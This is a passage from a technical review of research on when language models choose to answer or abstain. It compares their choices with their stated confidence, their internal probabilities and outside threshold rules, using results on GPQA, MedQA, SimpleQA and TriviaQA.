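Wu and colleagues looked for the source of the failure by removing parts of the task in their "risk-informing" prompts, which state the points for each outcome. They used four-option questions from GPQA, MedQA (medical licensing questions) and MMLU (which covers 57 subjects).

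In their most extreme setting, correct answers and refusals both scored 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. Answering could never raise the score, so refusing was the best choice regardless of confidence. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions, depending on the model.

The researchers then replaced the question with a gamble that used the same points. In one version, a treasure lies behind one of four doors, and the model can choose a door or stay outside. Across 100 wordings, the models refused to gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently recognize a bad bet, but they still answered when given a real question. Poor confidence estimates cannot explain this, because refusing was the right choice at any level of confidence.

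Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of dividing the full task into answering, estimating confidence, and comparing expected scores. The first used one prompt that asked for all three steps in a single reply. The second used a separate prompt for each step and passed the results from one to the next. The table gives average scores for six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families, as a share of the maximum. In the first three columns, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 8. In the last column, a correct answer earns 4 points and an error loses 1.

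| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA | GPQA, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points stated, no option to refuse | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.35 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.34 |
| Points stated, three steps in one reply | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.33 |
| Points stated, three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.30 |

Stating the points helped only a little at the high penalty, and listing the steps in one prompt was no better overall. Separate prompts helped much more, but the average scores on MedQA and GPQA were still below 0, the score for refusing every question. Separate prompts also lowered the low-risk scores, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

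GPT-4o's GPQA score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 with separate prompts, about what it would have earned by refusing everything, so some of the improvement may come from general caution. Its MedQA result is more convincing. It scored 0.475, compared with 0.147 when it had no option to refuse, so it must have withheld many wrong answers while still giving many correct ones.

The gain did not depend on better calibration. On MedQA, average calibration error was higher with separate prompts (0.27) than with the single three-step prompt (0.21), but the scores were much better. This may be partly because the models compared the expected scores more often, writing out the calculation in 42% of replies with separate prompts and 4% with the single prompt. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini wrote it out in only 1.5% of its replies with separate prompts, yet its score rose from −0.84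 to −0.08.

Better confidence estimates also helped. When asking for confidence, Wu and colleagues showed the model either its answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. Showing the answer alone gave better-calibrated numbers on MMLU and higher final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. The models therefore had two weaknesses, and fixing one did not remove the other.

Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored higher with separate prompts. With the 8-point penalty on GPQA, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Reasoning before answering was not enough to make these models apply the scoring rule well.

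### Small models that decline despite high stated confidence

Moon compared small open models' choices with their stated confidence. Each model had to answer a question without abstaining, then state the probability that its answer was correct. In a separate prompt, it received the same question with a stated threshold and could abstain.

On average, the models answered only 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5). The difference would be 100 points if their choices always followed their stated confidence. The average covers 10 of the 12 model versions and thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99. The result is sensitive to the grading method. With the simpler phrase search, the models answered 3.2 points less often when their stated confidence was above the threshold.

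The models sometimes declined questions when their stated confidence was above the threshold *t*, and sometimes answered when it was below. At *t* = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 declined 65% of the questions despite stating confidence above 75%. SmolLM3 mostly did the reverse. At *t* = 0.9, its released version answered 34% of the questions while stating confidence below 90%, and declined only 1% while stating confidence above 90%.

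OLMo 3 often did better by abstaining than it would have by acting on its stated confidence. It stated at least 90% confidence on 93% of its answers, but when forced to answer, none of the 12 versions was right more than 61% of the time. At *t* = 0.75, answering every question with 61% accuracy would have lost 0.56 points per question, while OLMo 3's actual choices lost 0.23. The mismatch between its stated confidence and its abstentions came mainly from stating too much confidence.

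### Supplying the probability

Moon's probe supplied the probability of being correct, which should help a model whose own estimate is poor. The choices still barely responded to the threshold, with an average score of 0.037, where 1 means following the rule exactly. The probe used 50 questions and presented the options of answering and abstaining in both orders to cancel any preference for either position.

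The average was higher, at 0.182, without an actual question, which fits the results for the treasure behind the doors. This average is less certain than the main result because the version without a question used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold.

A low score on the probe can have several causes, and the model families differed:

| Model, released version | Score on the probe | Response to the stated probability | Response to a higher threshold |
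|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.093 | Clear but gradual | In the right direction, but too small |
| OLMo 2 | 0.006 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Tulu 3 | 0.053 | Moderate, mixed with its own opinion | Slightly more willing to answer |
| SmolLM3 | 0.035 | Moderate, mixed with its own opinion | In the right direction, but too small |

OLMo 3 provides the clearest evidence that a model can have trouble using the threshold itself. In a statistical model of its choices, the probability it was given had 92% of the combined weight of that probability and OLMo 3's own assessment. Its choices changed so gradually around the cut-offs that it would have scored only about 0.2 even with the cut-offs in the right places. It scored less than half of that because its cut-off moved too little as the threshold rose.

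OLMo 2's choices hardly changed when the supplied probability rose from 20% to 95%. It did not use the number, so we can't tell much from its result about whether it could apply a threshold. SmolLM3, like Tulu 3, gave its own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. If such a model gives an answer that the prompt describes as 60% likely to be right, despite a threshold of 90%, it might be ignoring the threshold, or its own assessment might be higher than 60%.

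### Stated confidence can still predict abstention

Other experiments found a more consistent link between models' stated confidence and their choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* covers four models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 80B, on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. After each model answered a question, a separate prompt showed it its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers also asked the same question again with an option to abstain, and tested whether the chosen level predicted abstention.

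In all four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, both with and without a stated threshold. This held after the researchers accounted for question difficulty and for confidence measured from the model's token probabilities, even though the latter was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This finding is compatible with low policy consistency, because a model can base its choices on its stated confidence but use the wrong cut-off. For example, a model might abstain whenever its stated confidence is below 60%, whatever the penalty. Its choices would depend entirely on its stated confidence, and an analysis like this one would find a very strong link between the two. But at a penalty of 10, the model would be inconsistent every time it stated a confidence between 60% and 91%, because it would answer when it should abstain.

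The instructions also differed from RiskEval's in giving the threshold as a percentage and telling the model to estimate its confidence silently before choosing. Gemma's abstention depended heavily on the wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase in their main test, so Gemma's result shows what it could do with a favorable prompt. Wang and colleagues tried only two closely related prompts, too few to show that a tendency to answer is hard to override.

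### Separating the causes

Stated confidence was clearly miscalibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, where all ten models were badly overconfident, and in OLMo 3, which gave near-certain confidence for answers that were often wrong. Choices that followed these numbers more closely would still not be good. GPT-5-nano made a milder error on GSM8K, where its stated confidence was too low.

Applying the rule is a separate problem. The strongest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' setting where a correct answer earned nothing, so no error in confidence could justify answering. Moon's probe points the same way, because OLMo 3 gave heavy weight to the supplied probability but barely adjusted to the threshold. Moon notes that the probe cannot rule out other causes. Both experiments also used models that are older or much smaller than today's leading ones.

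The GPQA Diamond results are harder to explain, because GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was accurate enough to use but its choices didn't follow it. The model may have failed to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%, or it may have known the threshold but followed the instruction to give its best answer. It may also have relied on an internal estimate that was higher than its stated confidence. RiskEval does not separate these possibilities. A better test would state the threshold as a percentage, ask for the confidence before the decision, and leave out the request for a best answer. If GPT-5-nano then abstained when its stated confidence was below the threshold, the original prompt would be the likely cause. If it still answered, the arithmetic and the wording would be ruled out, but its stated confidence might still differ from the estimate behind its choice.

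## Do a model's choices follow its internal probabilities?

Internal probabilities can predict which questions a language model declines, but the confidence below which it declines doesn't match the threshold set in the prompt. In an experiment with GPT-4o, the prompt set a threshold of 10%, but the model's actual cut-off was about 60%. Some internal probabilities are also only weakly related to whether an answer is correct, and a model can be well calibrated on those while getting almost every answer wrong.

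### Which probabilities estimate correctness?

Researchers read at least four probabilities from a model's output, and each describes a different event.

| Probability | Example | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A string | "3 July" as the next words | This exact text comes next |
| A multiple-choice letter | "B" as the next token | Option B is right, assuming that one option is |
| P(True) | "True", after the question and the answer "3 July" | The given answer is correct |
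| P(IK), short for "I know" | "Yes", after "Do you know the answer?" | The model can answer, before it has tried |

A string's probability depends on wording and context as well as on facts, so it can be a good guide to correctness in one model and useless in another. Moon averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. In the base version of OLMo 3, which was trained only to predict text, a correct answer had a higher average than a wrong one 89% of the time. In two reasoning models built on OLMo 3, the figures were 45% and 55%, close to chance, possibly because a reasoning model usually reaches an answer before it writes the final version, so the final tokens are likely whether or not the answer is right.

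Answer letters avoid the problem of wording, but the list of options provides information about the answer. In one multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a question about who won an engineering award has "Golden Gate" as an option. A model with no information about the award can rule out that option, and even a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct.

P(True) is the most direct estimate because it concerns whether the answer the model gave is correct. It still needs recalibration against graded answers, since in one version of SmolLM3 the average P(True) was 28 percentage points above the model's accuracy. P(IK) also needs recalibration, and it can't reflect information that emerges as the model produces an answer.

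### Calibrated and almost always wrong

Suppose a model has no information about certain people's birthdays, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The probabilities match the frequencies, because each date is right for about one person in 365. But if the model picks a date according to these probabilities, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. A behaviorally calibrated model would abstain at any threshold above 0.3%. At *t* = 0.5, answering would lose 0.99 points per question on average.

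The errors here come from using the probabilities to imitate text, not from the probabilities themselves. A 1/365 chance of being right is an excellent reason to abstain. But if the training text usually gives a date after "was born on", a model that matches the text will give one too, whether or not it has any basis for choosing that date.

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Their setting has questions with one correct answer each, chosen at random so that no pattern connects them. The training text contains only correct answers and statements like "I don't know". Let *s* be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

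error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and *δ* measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20% and *N* is 100 million, a model with *δ* = 0 gives false answers at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%.

Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing used the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday examples appear only once, roughly 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to *s*, so the bound can't be improved much. The bound implies little about errors on facts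 that the text repeats often, such as the capitals of countries.

The term *δ* measures calibration in this theorem. It is calculated from the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, and it equals the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. The model that spreads its probability over 365 dates gives no date a probability above 1/364, so both shares are 0, and so is *δ*. If a model always replies "I don't know" but the text always gives a date, that reply makes up all of the model's output and none of the text, so *δ* is 1, the worst possible value. The lower bound then falls below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

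When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", they mean poorly matched to the training text. A model that abstains on birthdays it doesn't know can still have a P(True) that matches its accuracy and choose correctly between answering and abstaining at every threshold.

### Sharper letters after preference training

Training after the text-prediction stage makes some token probabilities less calibrated. Moon tested the four small-model families on 500 multiple-choice questions, once after supervised fine-tuning on example replies and again after the preference optimization that followed. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen letter minus accuracy. Overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between the stages (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1), and by at least 6 points in every family,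 while accuracy hardly changed.

The models' letter probabilities had become sharper, with very little change in how well they separated right from wrong answers. For example, with two options, squaring the odds turns a 70% probability into 84% and a 60% probability into 69%. Both move further from 50%, but their order stays the same. Flattening all the probabilities by the same factor removed nearly all the difference in calibration between the stages.

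Over the same stages, scores under a stated threshold of 0.75 improved in all four families. OLMo 3's rose from −0.79 to −0.28, still worse than always abstaining. So the probabilities on the answer letters became less calibrated while the choices about when to answer got better, although Moon measured the two on different questions. Kalai and colleagues recommend a different kind of miscalibration, in which a model moves probability from guesses to "I don't know". These models moved it to the most probable letter instead, which does not prevent errors.

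### Predicting which questions a model declines

Researchers infer an animal's confidence from whether it chooses to take a test, since it can't say how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, adapts this design to language models in four phases. The main results are for GPT-4o.

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions. The models could not yet abstain, so this probability can't simply reflect a decision to do so. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

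The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. The confidence from the first phase predicted these choices, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the question's topic and wording, or how much related text Wikipedia had. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Near that point, each extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. (The coefficients printed for the simplest statistical model imply a point of 56%, but those of the fullest model agree with 77%.)

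GPT-4o shifted gradually from declining to answering as its confidence rose. On the fitted curve, it declines about 29% of questions at 95% confidence and answers about 21% at 50% confidence. It always gave its most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the spread, which must come from differences between questions that the measured confidence does not capture.

The other models also declined more often when their confidence was low, but from very different starting points:

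| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Declined in phase two | Confidence at which answering and abstaining were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 39% |

These cut-offs partly reflect the prompt. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. A neutral prompt might have produced much lower cut-offs.

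Following its confidence also did not make GPT-4o's abstentions very accurate. When it had to answer all 1,000 questions, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it withheld 53% of its correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

One reason is that the confidence signal was imperfect. GPT-4o's confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in about 75% of comparisons. Another is that something besides confidence affected the choices. Gemma's activations (its internal numerical state) just before it answered in the first phase predicted its later abstentions, even after the researchers accounted for both the option probability and the model's stated confidence. The part of the activations that predicted correctness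 added nothing, so the extra information was not about which answers were right. The researchers don't know what it represents.

### Changing the confidence signal

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise because some third factor affects both, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations directly. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only weakly. Gemma answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They used the average difference between the two groups' activations as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations while it answered 500 new questions.

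Abstention was about 28% with no intervention. At the strongest settings, pushing toward low confidence raised it to 66.5% and pushing toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, so the direction affects the choice to abstain.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers built it from the second phase, when abstaining was already an option, and chose the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of abstaining. The direction might therefore encode readiness to answer, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right. A direction built from the first phase would be a cleaner test, although the researchers chose the second because such interventions usually work best in the context they come from.

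The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to a choice. This split is weak evidence because their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most likely token, so the measure is nearly the same as the outcome.

The intervention mainly changed how many questions Gemma answered. It answered 33.5% of questions at the lowest-confidence setting and 93% at the highest, while its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Accuracy would have fallen much further if Gemma could estimate well how likely it was to get each question right and had added the likeliest ones first.

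### Changing the stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence from the first phase had effects of similar size. In percentages, the fitted threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

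*t* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's balance point was a threshold of 46% instead of 80%, so it was far too cautious. Solving for confidence gives the cut-off it used at each stated threshold:

| Stated threshold | Cut-off under the rule | GPT-4o's fitted cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 104% |

The last value means that GPT-4o would abstain more than half the time at a threshold of 90% even if it were completely certain.

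Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained 47% of the time at a threshold of 10%, which fits this curve. All of those abstentions broke the rule, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

The prompt may explain some of this caution. It described abstaining as a request for advice from an "oracle" model that, according to an earlier sentence, knew all the correct answers. No points were at stake, so abstaining had no stated penalty. A model trained to be helpful might reasonably abstain even when its confidence was above the threshold.

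Raising the threshold by 10 percentage points raised the fitted cut-off by 5.6 points in GPT-4o, 6.7 in Qwen, 9.5 in DeepSeek and 15 in Gemma. DeepSeek was closest to the ideal 10, but its choices changed more gradually with the threshold than the other models' did. Gemma's figure comes from its specially selected paraphrase. With GPT-4o's prompt, the threshold had no significant effect on Gemma.

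The fourth phase also shows why it matters when confidence is measured. Option probabilities taken from the prompt that stated the threshold predicted GPT-4o's abstentions almost perfectly, and the threshold seemed to add very little to the prediction because it had already changed those probabilities. Anyone who measured confidence only at that stage could conclude that the model was following its confidence closely, when the probabilities partly reflected the decision itself.

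### Comparing choices with P(True) and P(IK)

Moon used selection regret to compare the small open models' choices with P(True) and P(IK). Selection regret is positive when using one of these signals to decide which answers to withhold would have withheld fewer correct answers than the model did.

| How Moon graded the comparison | Regret against P(True) | Regret against P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, 12 model versions | 0.068 | −0.059 |
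| Only questions whose answer did not change between prompts | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| Each answer graded as given under the threshold | 0.148 | 0.021 |
| Main method, 4 versions only | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Phrase search, same 4 versions | 0.296 | 0.172 |

By the main method, the models' choices reflected less information about errors than P(True) did, and perhaps slightly more than P(IK) did. The comparison with P(IK) is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from −0.119 to 0.005 and its sign depends on the grading. Even for P(True), regret ranged from −0.290 to 0.188 across individual versions.

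Changes in a model's answers have a large effect on regret because many of these models rarely abstain. If a model declines 50 of 1,000 questions, its regret is the number of extra correct answers withheld, divided by 50. Suppose 10 of the 950 answers it gives under the threshold are wrong, but its forced answers to the same 10 questions were right. Grading the answers as given can then raise the regret by 0.2, even though the model declined the same 50 questions. Keeping only unchanged answers avoids this problem but leaves even fewer declined questions to compare. Under that restriction, the regret of individual versions ranged from −0.57 to 0.50.

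The choice of grader also matters because the phrase search counts OLMo 3's vague replies as attempts, so the model loses credit for some of its best decisions. The search also found too few abstentions in eight of the 12 versions to calculate regret. Among the remaining four, one version of Tulu 3 had a regret of 0.696 against P(True), based on a single threshold. Without that version, the average falls from 0.296 to 0.163.

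P(IK) had another problem in one version of Tulu 3. On 82% of questions, that model gave most of its probability to tokens other than the two letters for "yes" and "no". When both letters are unlikely, the ratio between them may be a poor measure of what the model knows.

In these results, whether small models appear to follow P(True) or ignore it depends on grading decisions that an evaluator could easily make without noticing their effect. The results therefore don't establish either conclusion.

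### Ranking questions and placing the cut-off

To abstain well, a model must rank the questions by its chance of being right and place the cut-off at the stated threshold. Internal confidence can guide the ranking even if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

The clearest example comes from Moon's prompts that offered "I abstain" as a reply. With these prompts, the 12 small models answered only 7% to 9% of questions, whether the threshold was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Their forced answers to the questions they chose were right about 85% of the time, compared with 47% for all questions. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) gave between 87% and 89%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So the models ranked questions about as well as P(True) did, at least for the highest-ranked questions, but they answered about the same number at every threshold, even though they should have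 answered many more at *t* = 0.5.

GPT-4o's cut-off did move, but only a little over half as much as it should have, and it started much too high. The two studies therefore disagree about whether a stated threshold has any effect, but both find that models misplace the cut-off. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and multiple-choice questions with one-token replies, while Moon's models had to produce the answers themselves.

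If a model's cut-off moves predictably with the stated threshold, users can correct it by stating a different number. On the fitted curve, a stated threshold of about 37% would get GPT-4o to answer above 75% confidence, at least for questions and prompts like these. For Moon's models with the "I abstain" line, no threshold between 50% and 90% would have made a noticeable difference.

It also matters to anyone who infers a model's confidence from its abstentions. The fitted curve suggests that when GPT-4o declines a question at a stated threshold of 10%, its confidence could easily be 50%. Someone who took the instruction at face value would infer a confidence below 10%.

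## Can a reported probability and an outside rule replace the model's own choice?

For someone who only needs reliable answers, a program that withholds low-confidence answers often does better than leaving the choice to the model. To set its cut-off well, the program usually needs graded answers to questions similar to those users ask. If the graded questions differ too much, the program can do worse than withholding every answer. It can't replace the model's choices as evidence of how the model behaves, because the program decides when to abstain.

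This arrangement applies the external threshold, used earlier to derive a probability score, to a signal such as a stated percentage or P(True). The answer and the signal don't depend on *t*, so coverage never rises as *t* increases, and an answer that the program withholds at 0.5 can't reappear at 0.9. Small open models often broke this pattern when they decided for themselves whether to answer.

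The program can respond to the threshold in an orderly way without being useful. For example, if a model always reports 95% confidence, the program shows every answer at *t* = 0.9, no matter how many are wrong.

### Applying the threshold to stated confidence

Wang and colleagues later applied this kind of rule to the RiskEval replies, using each model's stated confidence and the threshold implied by the penalty. The table shows average scores for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + *L*, and always abstaining earns 0.

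| Model | Average stated confidence | Model's own choices | Outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule raised the score of all ten models, but every score stayed below 0. A program that ignored the stated confidence and withheld every answer would have scored higher for each model, so the gains may come largely from answering less. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was far below the lowest threshold of 91%, so the rule probably withheld nearly all its answers. Gemini 3 Flash stated higher confidence, and the program showed more of its wrong answers. Each error loses slightly less than 1 point, so a score of −0.169 means the program still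 showed wrong answers to at least 17% of the questions.

These penalties also keep the highest possible score close to 0. A correct answer earns 0.09 points at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100, so the results mostly measure how many errors the rule prevented. When Wang and colleagues averaged over all penalties, including the low ones, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.005 with the rule, the only positive result on this exam. On the easier GPQA Diamond questions, three models scored above 0 at the high penalties, but none by more than 0.007.

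### Recalibrating P(True)

Wang and colleagues used the stated confidence without correcting it, although it was usually much too high on Humanity's Last Exam. Moon corrected the confidence signal before applying the threshold. Moon first had each model answer under an instruction never to abstain, then measured P(True) for that answer in a new chat, averaging over both orders of the options "true" and "false".

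The correction uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function to graded answers. The function gives the share of correct answers at each level of P(True), and it never falls as P(True) rises. If answers with a P(True) near 0.95 were right only 60% of the time, their corrected probability would be about 60%. The method can therefore change where the cut-off falls, but it can't rank an answer above one with a higher P(True).

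Moon divided the 500 test questions into five parts and corrected the probabilities in each part using grades from the other four. An answer's own grade therefore never affected its probability, but all the grades came from the same mix of questions as the test. The table compares the rule with the models' own choices under the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply. It gives averages for the 12 small model versions, with scores converted to the penalty scheme.

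| *t* | Coverage, outside rule | Coverage, "I abstain" prompt | Accuracy, outside rule | Accuracy, "I abstain" prompt | Score, outside rule | Score, "I abstain" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 7% | 71% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 9% | 82% | 84% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 8% | 89% | 81% | 0.01 | −0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rule clearly scored higher than the models' own choices, both on average and for each of the 12 versions. Its answers were less accurate, but it gave more than six times as many, and at this threshold an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth giving. At 0.75, the difference could easily be due to chance. At 0.9, the rule had a small advantage, mostly because the models lost points under the "I abstain" prompt. The rule scored barely more than it would have by withholding every answer. Someone who knew which answers were right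 would have scored 0.47 at every threshold, so even with well-matched grades the rule achieved only about two fifths of the possible gain at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9.

Moon also tried eight other open models at 0.75, and the rule scored higher than the "I abstain" prompt for seven of them. The exception was OLMo 3.1 32B, which scored 0.14 with the prompt and 0.03 with the rule. OLMo 2 32B did about as well with Kalai and colleagues' original instruction (0.33) as with the rule (0.30). An outside rule therefore doesn't always improve the score, although these comparisons have no error margins.

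Without the correction, the rule performed badly, scoring an average of −0.40 for the 12 small model versions with a threshold of 0.75 on raw P(True). For the released OLMo 3, Moon tested the correction with different numbers of graded answers to separate TriviaQA questions. At *t* = 0.75, the score was −0.89 with no grades, −0.04 with 100, +0.02 with 200 and +0.04 with all 2,540, so a few hundred grades gave most of the benefit. But at *t* = 0.9, the rule still scored slightly below 0 with all 2,540, perhaps because too few answers had a high P(True) to show how accurate such answers were.

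### When the questions change

A company adding a confidence filter to a chatbot may have graded the answers to last year's questions but not this year's. Moon tested a similar situation by fitting the correction on one dataset and applying it to another. The table gives average scores under the penalty scheme, calculated from Moon's results.

| Fitted on | Applied to | *t* | Outside rule | "I abstain" prompt |
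|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.75 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

With a correction fitted on TriviaQA, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions at *t* = 0.75. Judging from the score and coverage, only about half of those answers were right, so withholding everything would have scored much better. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but the program still scored above 0 at every threshold. The two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and how well known their subjects are, and Moon's test can't show which of these differences mattered.

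The same grades did not reliably help Moon choose a prompt either. For each model version, Moon picked the original instruction, the "I abstain" prompt, or always abstaining, depending on which did best on TriviaQA. On PopQA, this choice worked much better than the transferred rule at 0.75 but worse at 0.5, where it scored −0.12.

Terven and colleagues found a similar failure with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They corrected P(True) with a logistic curve fitted to 500 graded TriviaQA questions. At *t* = 0.65, the program answered 40% of new TriviaQA questions and was right on 77% of those. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, it answered 21% and was right on only 37% of those. Their grading rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording, which makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was.

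They also trained a second copy of the model to judge the first one's answers, using 8,000 graded examples. This helped on TriviaQA, especially at *t* = 0.85, where the program had shown only two answers to 2,000 questions. With the trained judge, it showed answers to 21% of the questions, and 89% of those answers were right. On NQ-Open, the judge also ranked answers better than P(True) did, but the average score was still slightly below 0. After people corrected some of the grades, the score was too close to 0 to tell whether the program did better or worse than withholding every answer.

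Cut-offs are much more dependable when new questions are similar to those used to set them. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set a cut-off on one half of a test set to produce a chosen abstention rate, and the actual rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of it on average. This shows that the abstention rate carries over between similar questions, but keeping the error rate low on different questions is harder. Certified abstention rules don't fully solve that problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules designed to keep errors to 10% of answered cases. Under changed conditions, they missed this target in 3 to 6 of every 27 tests, depending on the model and the rule.

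### The case for each arrangement

An outside rule is easy to inspect. The program can store each answer with its confidence and the threshold, so an operator can see why the program withheld an answer and check whether that answer was right. The operator can also use the stored answers to work out what a different threshold would have done, without running the model again. If errors become more common, the operator can raise the threshold or refit the correction without retraining the model. When a model abstains by itself, the operator can only approximate the withheld answer by forcing one in another query.

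But an outside rule requires ongoing work. The model has to produce an answer even if nobody will see it, and P(True) takes at least one more query. The model can state its confidence in the same reply as the answer, but that confidence may still need correcting. Someone also has to grade a sample of answers, and grade new ones when the questions change. A model that decides for itself whether to answer needs none of this during use, though it may need training to decide well.

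He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, compared two kinds of trained model. One learned to decide whether to answer based on a threshold in its prompt. The other learned to report its confidence, and a program applied the threshold. At threshold *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t* and an error lost *t*. Across eight benchmarks and ten thresholds, the model's own choices scored higher than the program's with 30-billion-parameter models (0.261 against 0.236) but lower with 4-billion-parameter ones (0.214 against 0.235).

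The larger model's advantage over the outside rule came from factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, the model's own choices scored −0.13 and the outside rule scored −0.31, although always abstaining would have beaten both. The outside rule was slightly ahead on four of the five math and science benchmarks. The two methods also made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions, so the difference probably came largely from where they set their cut-offs. Recalibrating the reported confidence might have reduced the gap, but He and colleagues did not do this.

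The model also reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so the program made the same choices at *t* = 0.81 as at *t* = 0.89. Recalibration would not have fixed this, because it can change the reported values but can't separate answers that received the same one. When the model that made its own choices was tested on competition math problems at thresholds 0.01 apart, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly with the threshold.

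A model given the threshold can also change its answer, for instance by giving a season instead of a date, whereas a program can only show or withhold the answer it receives. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate models for different error penalties on math problems. Whenever errors carried a penalty, these models scored higher than another trained model whose answers were withheld if its stated confidence fell below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that their models had learned different ways of answering, not just different cut-offs for the same answers. However, their method requires training a new model for each penalty, while a program only needs a new threshold.

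### What the results show about the model

A good score can reflect the abilities of the model or of the system around it. The table assumes the questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points.

| Who decides when to answer | What a good score shows about the model | What the surrounding system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given *t* in the prompt | Its choices suit the threshold | The wording of the prompt |
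| A program using the model's reported confidence | Its numbers are accurate enough to act on | The comparison with *t* |
| A program using a recalibrated signal | Its signal helps separate right answers from wrong ones | Accurate numbers and the comparison with *t* |
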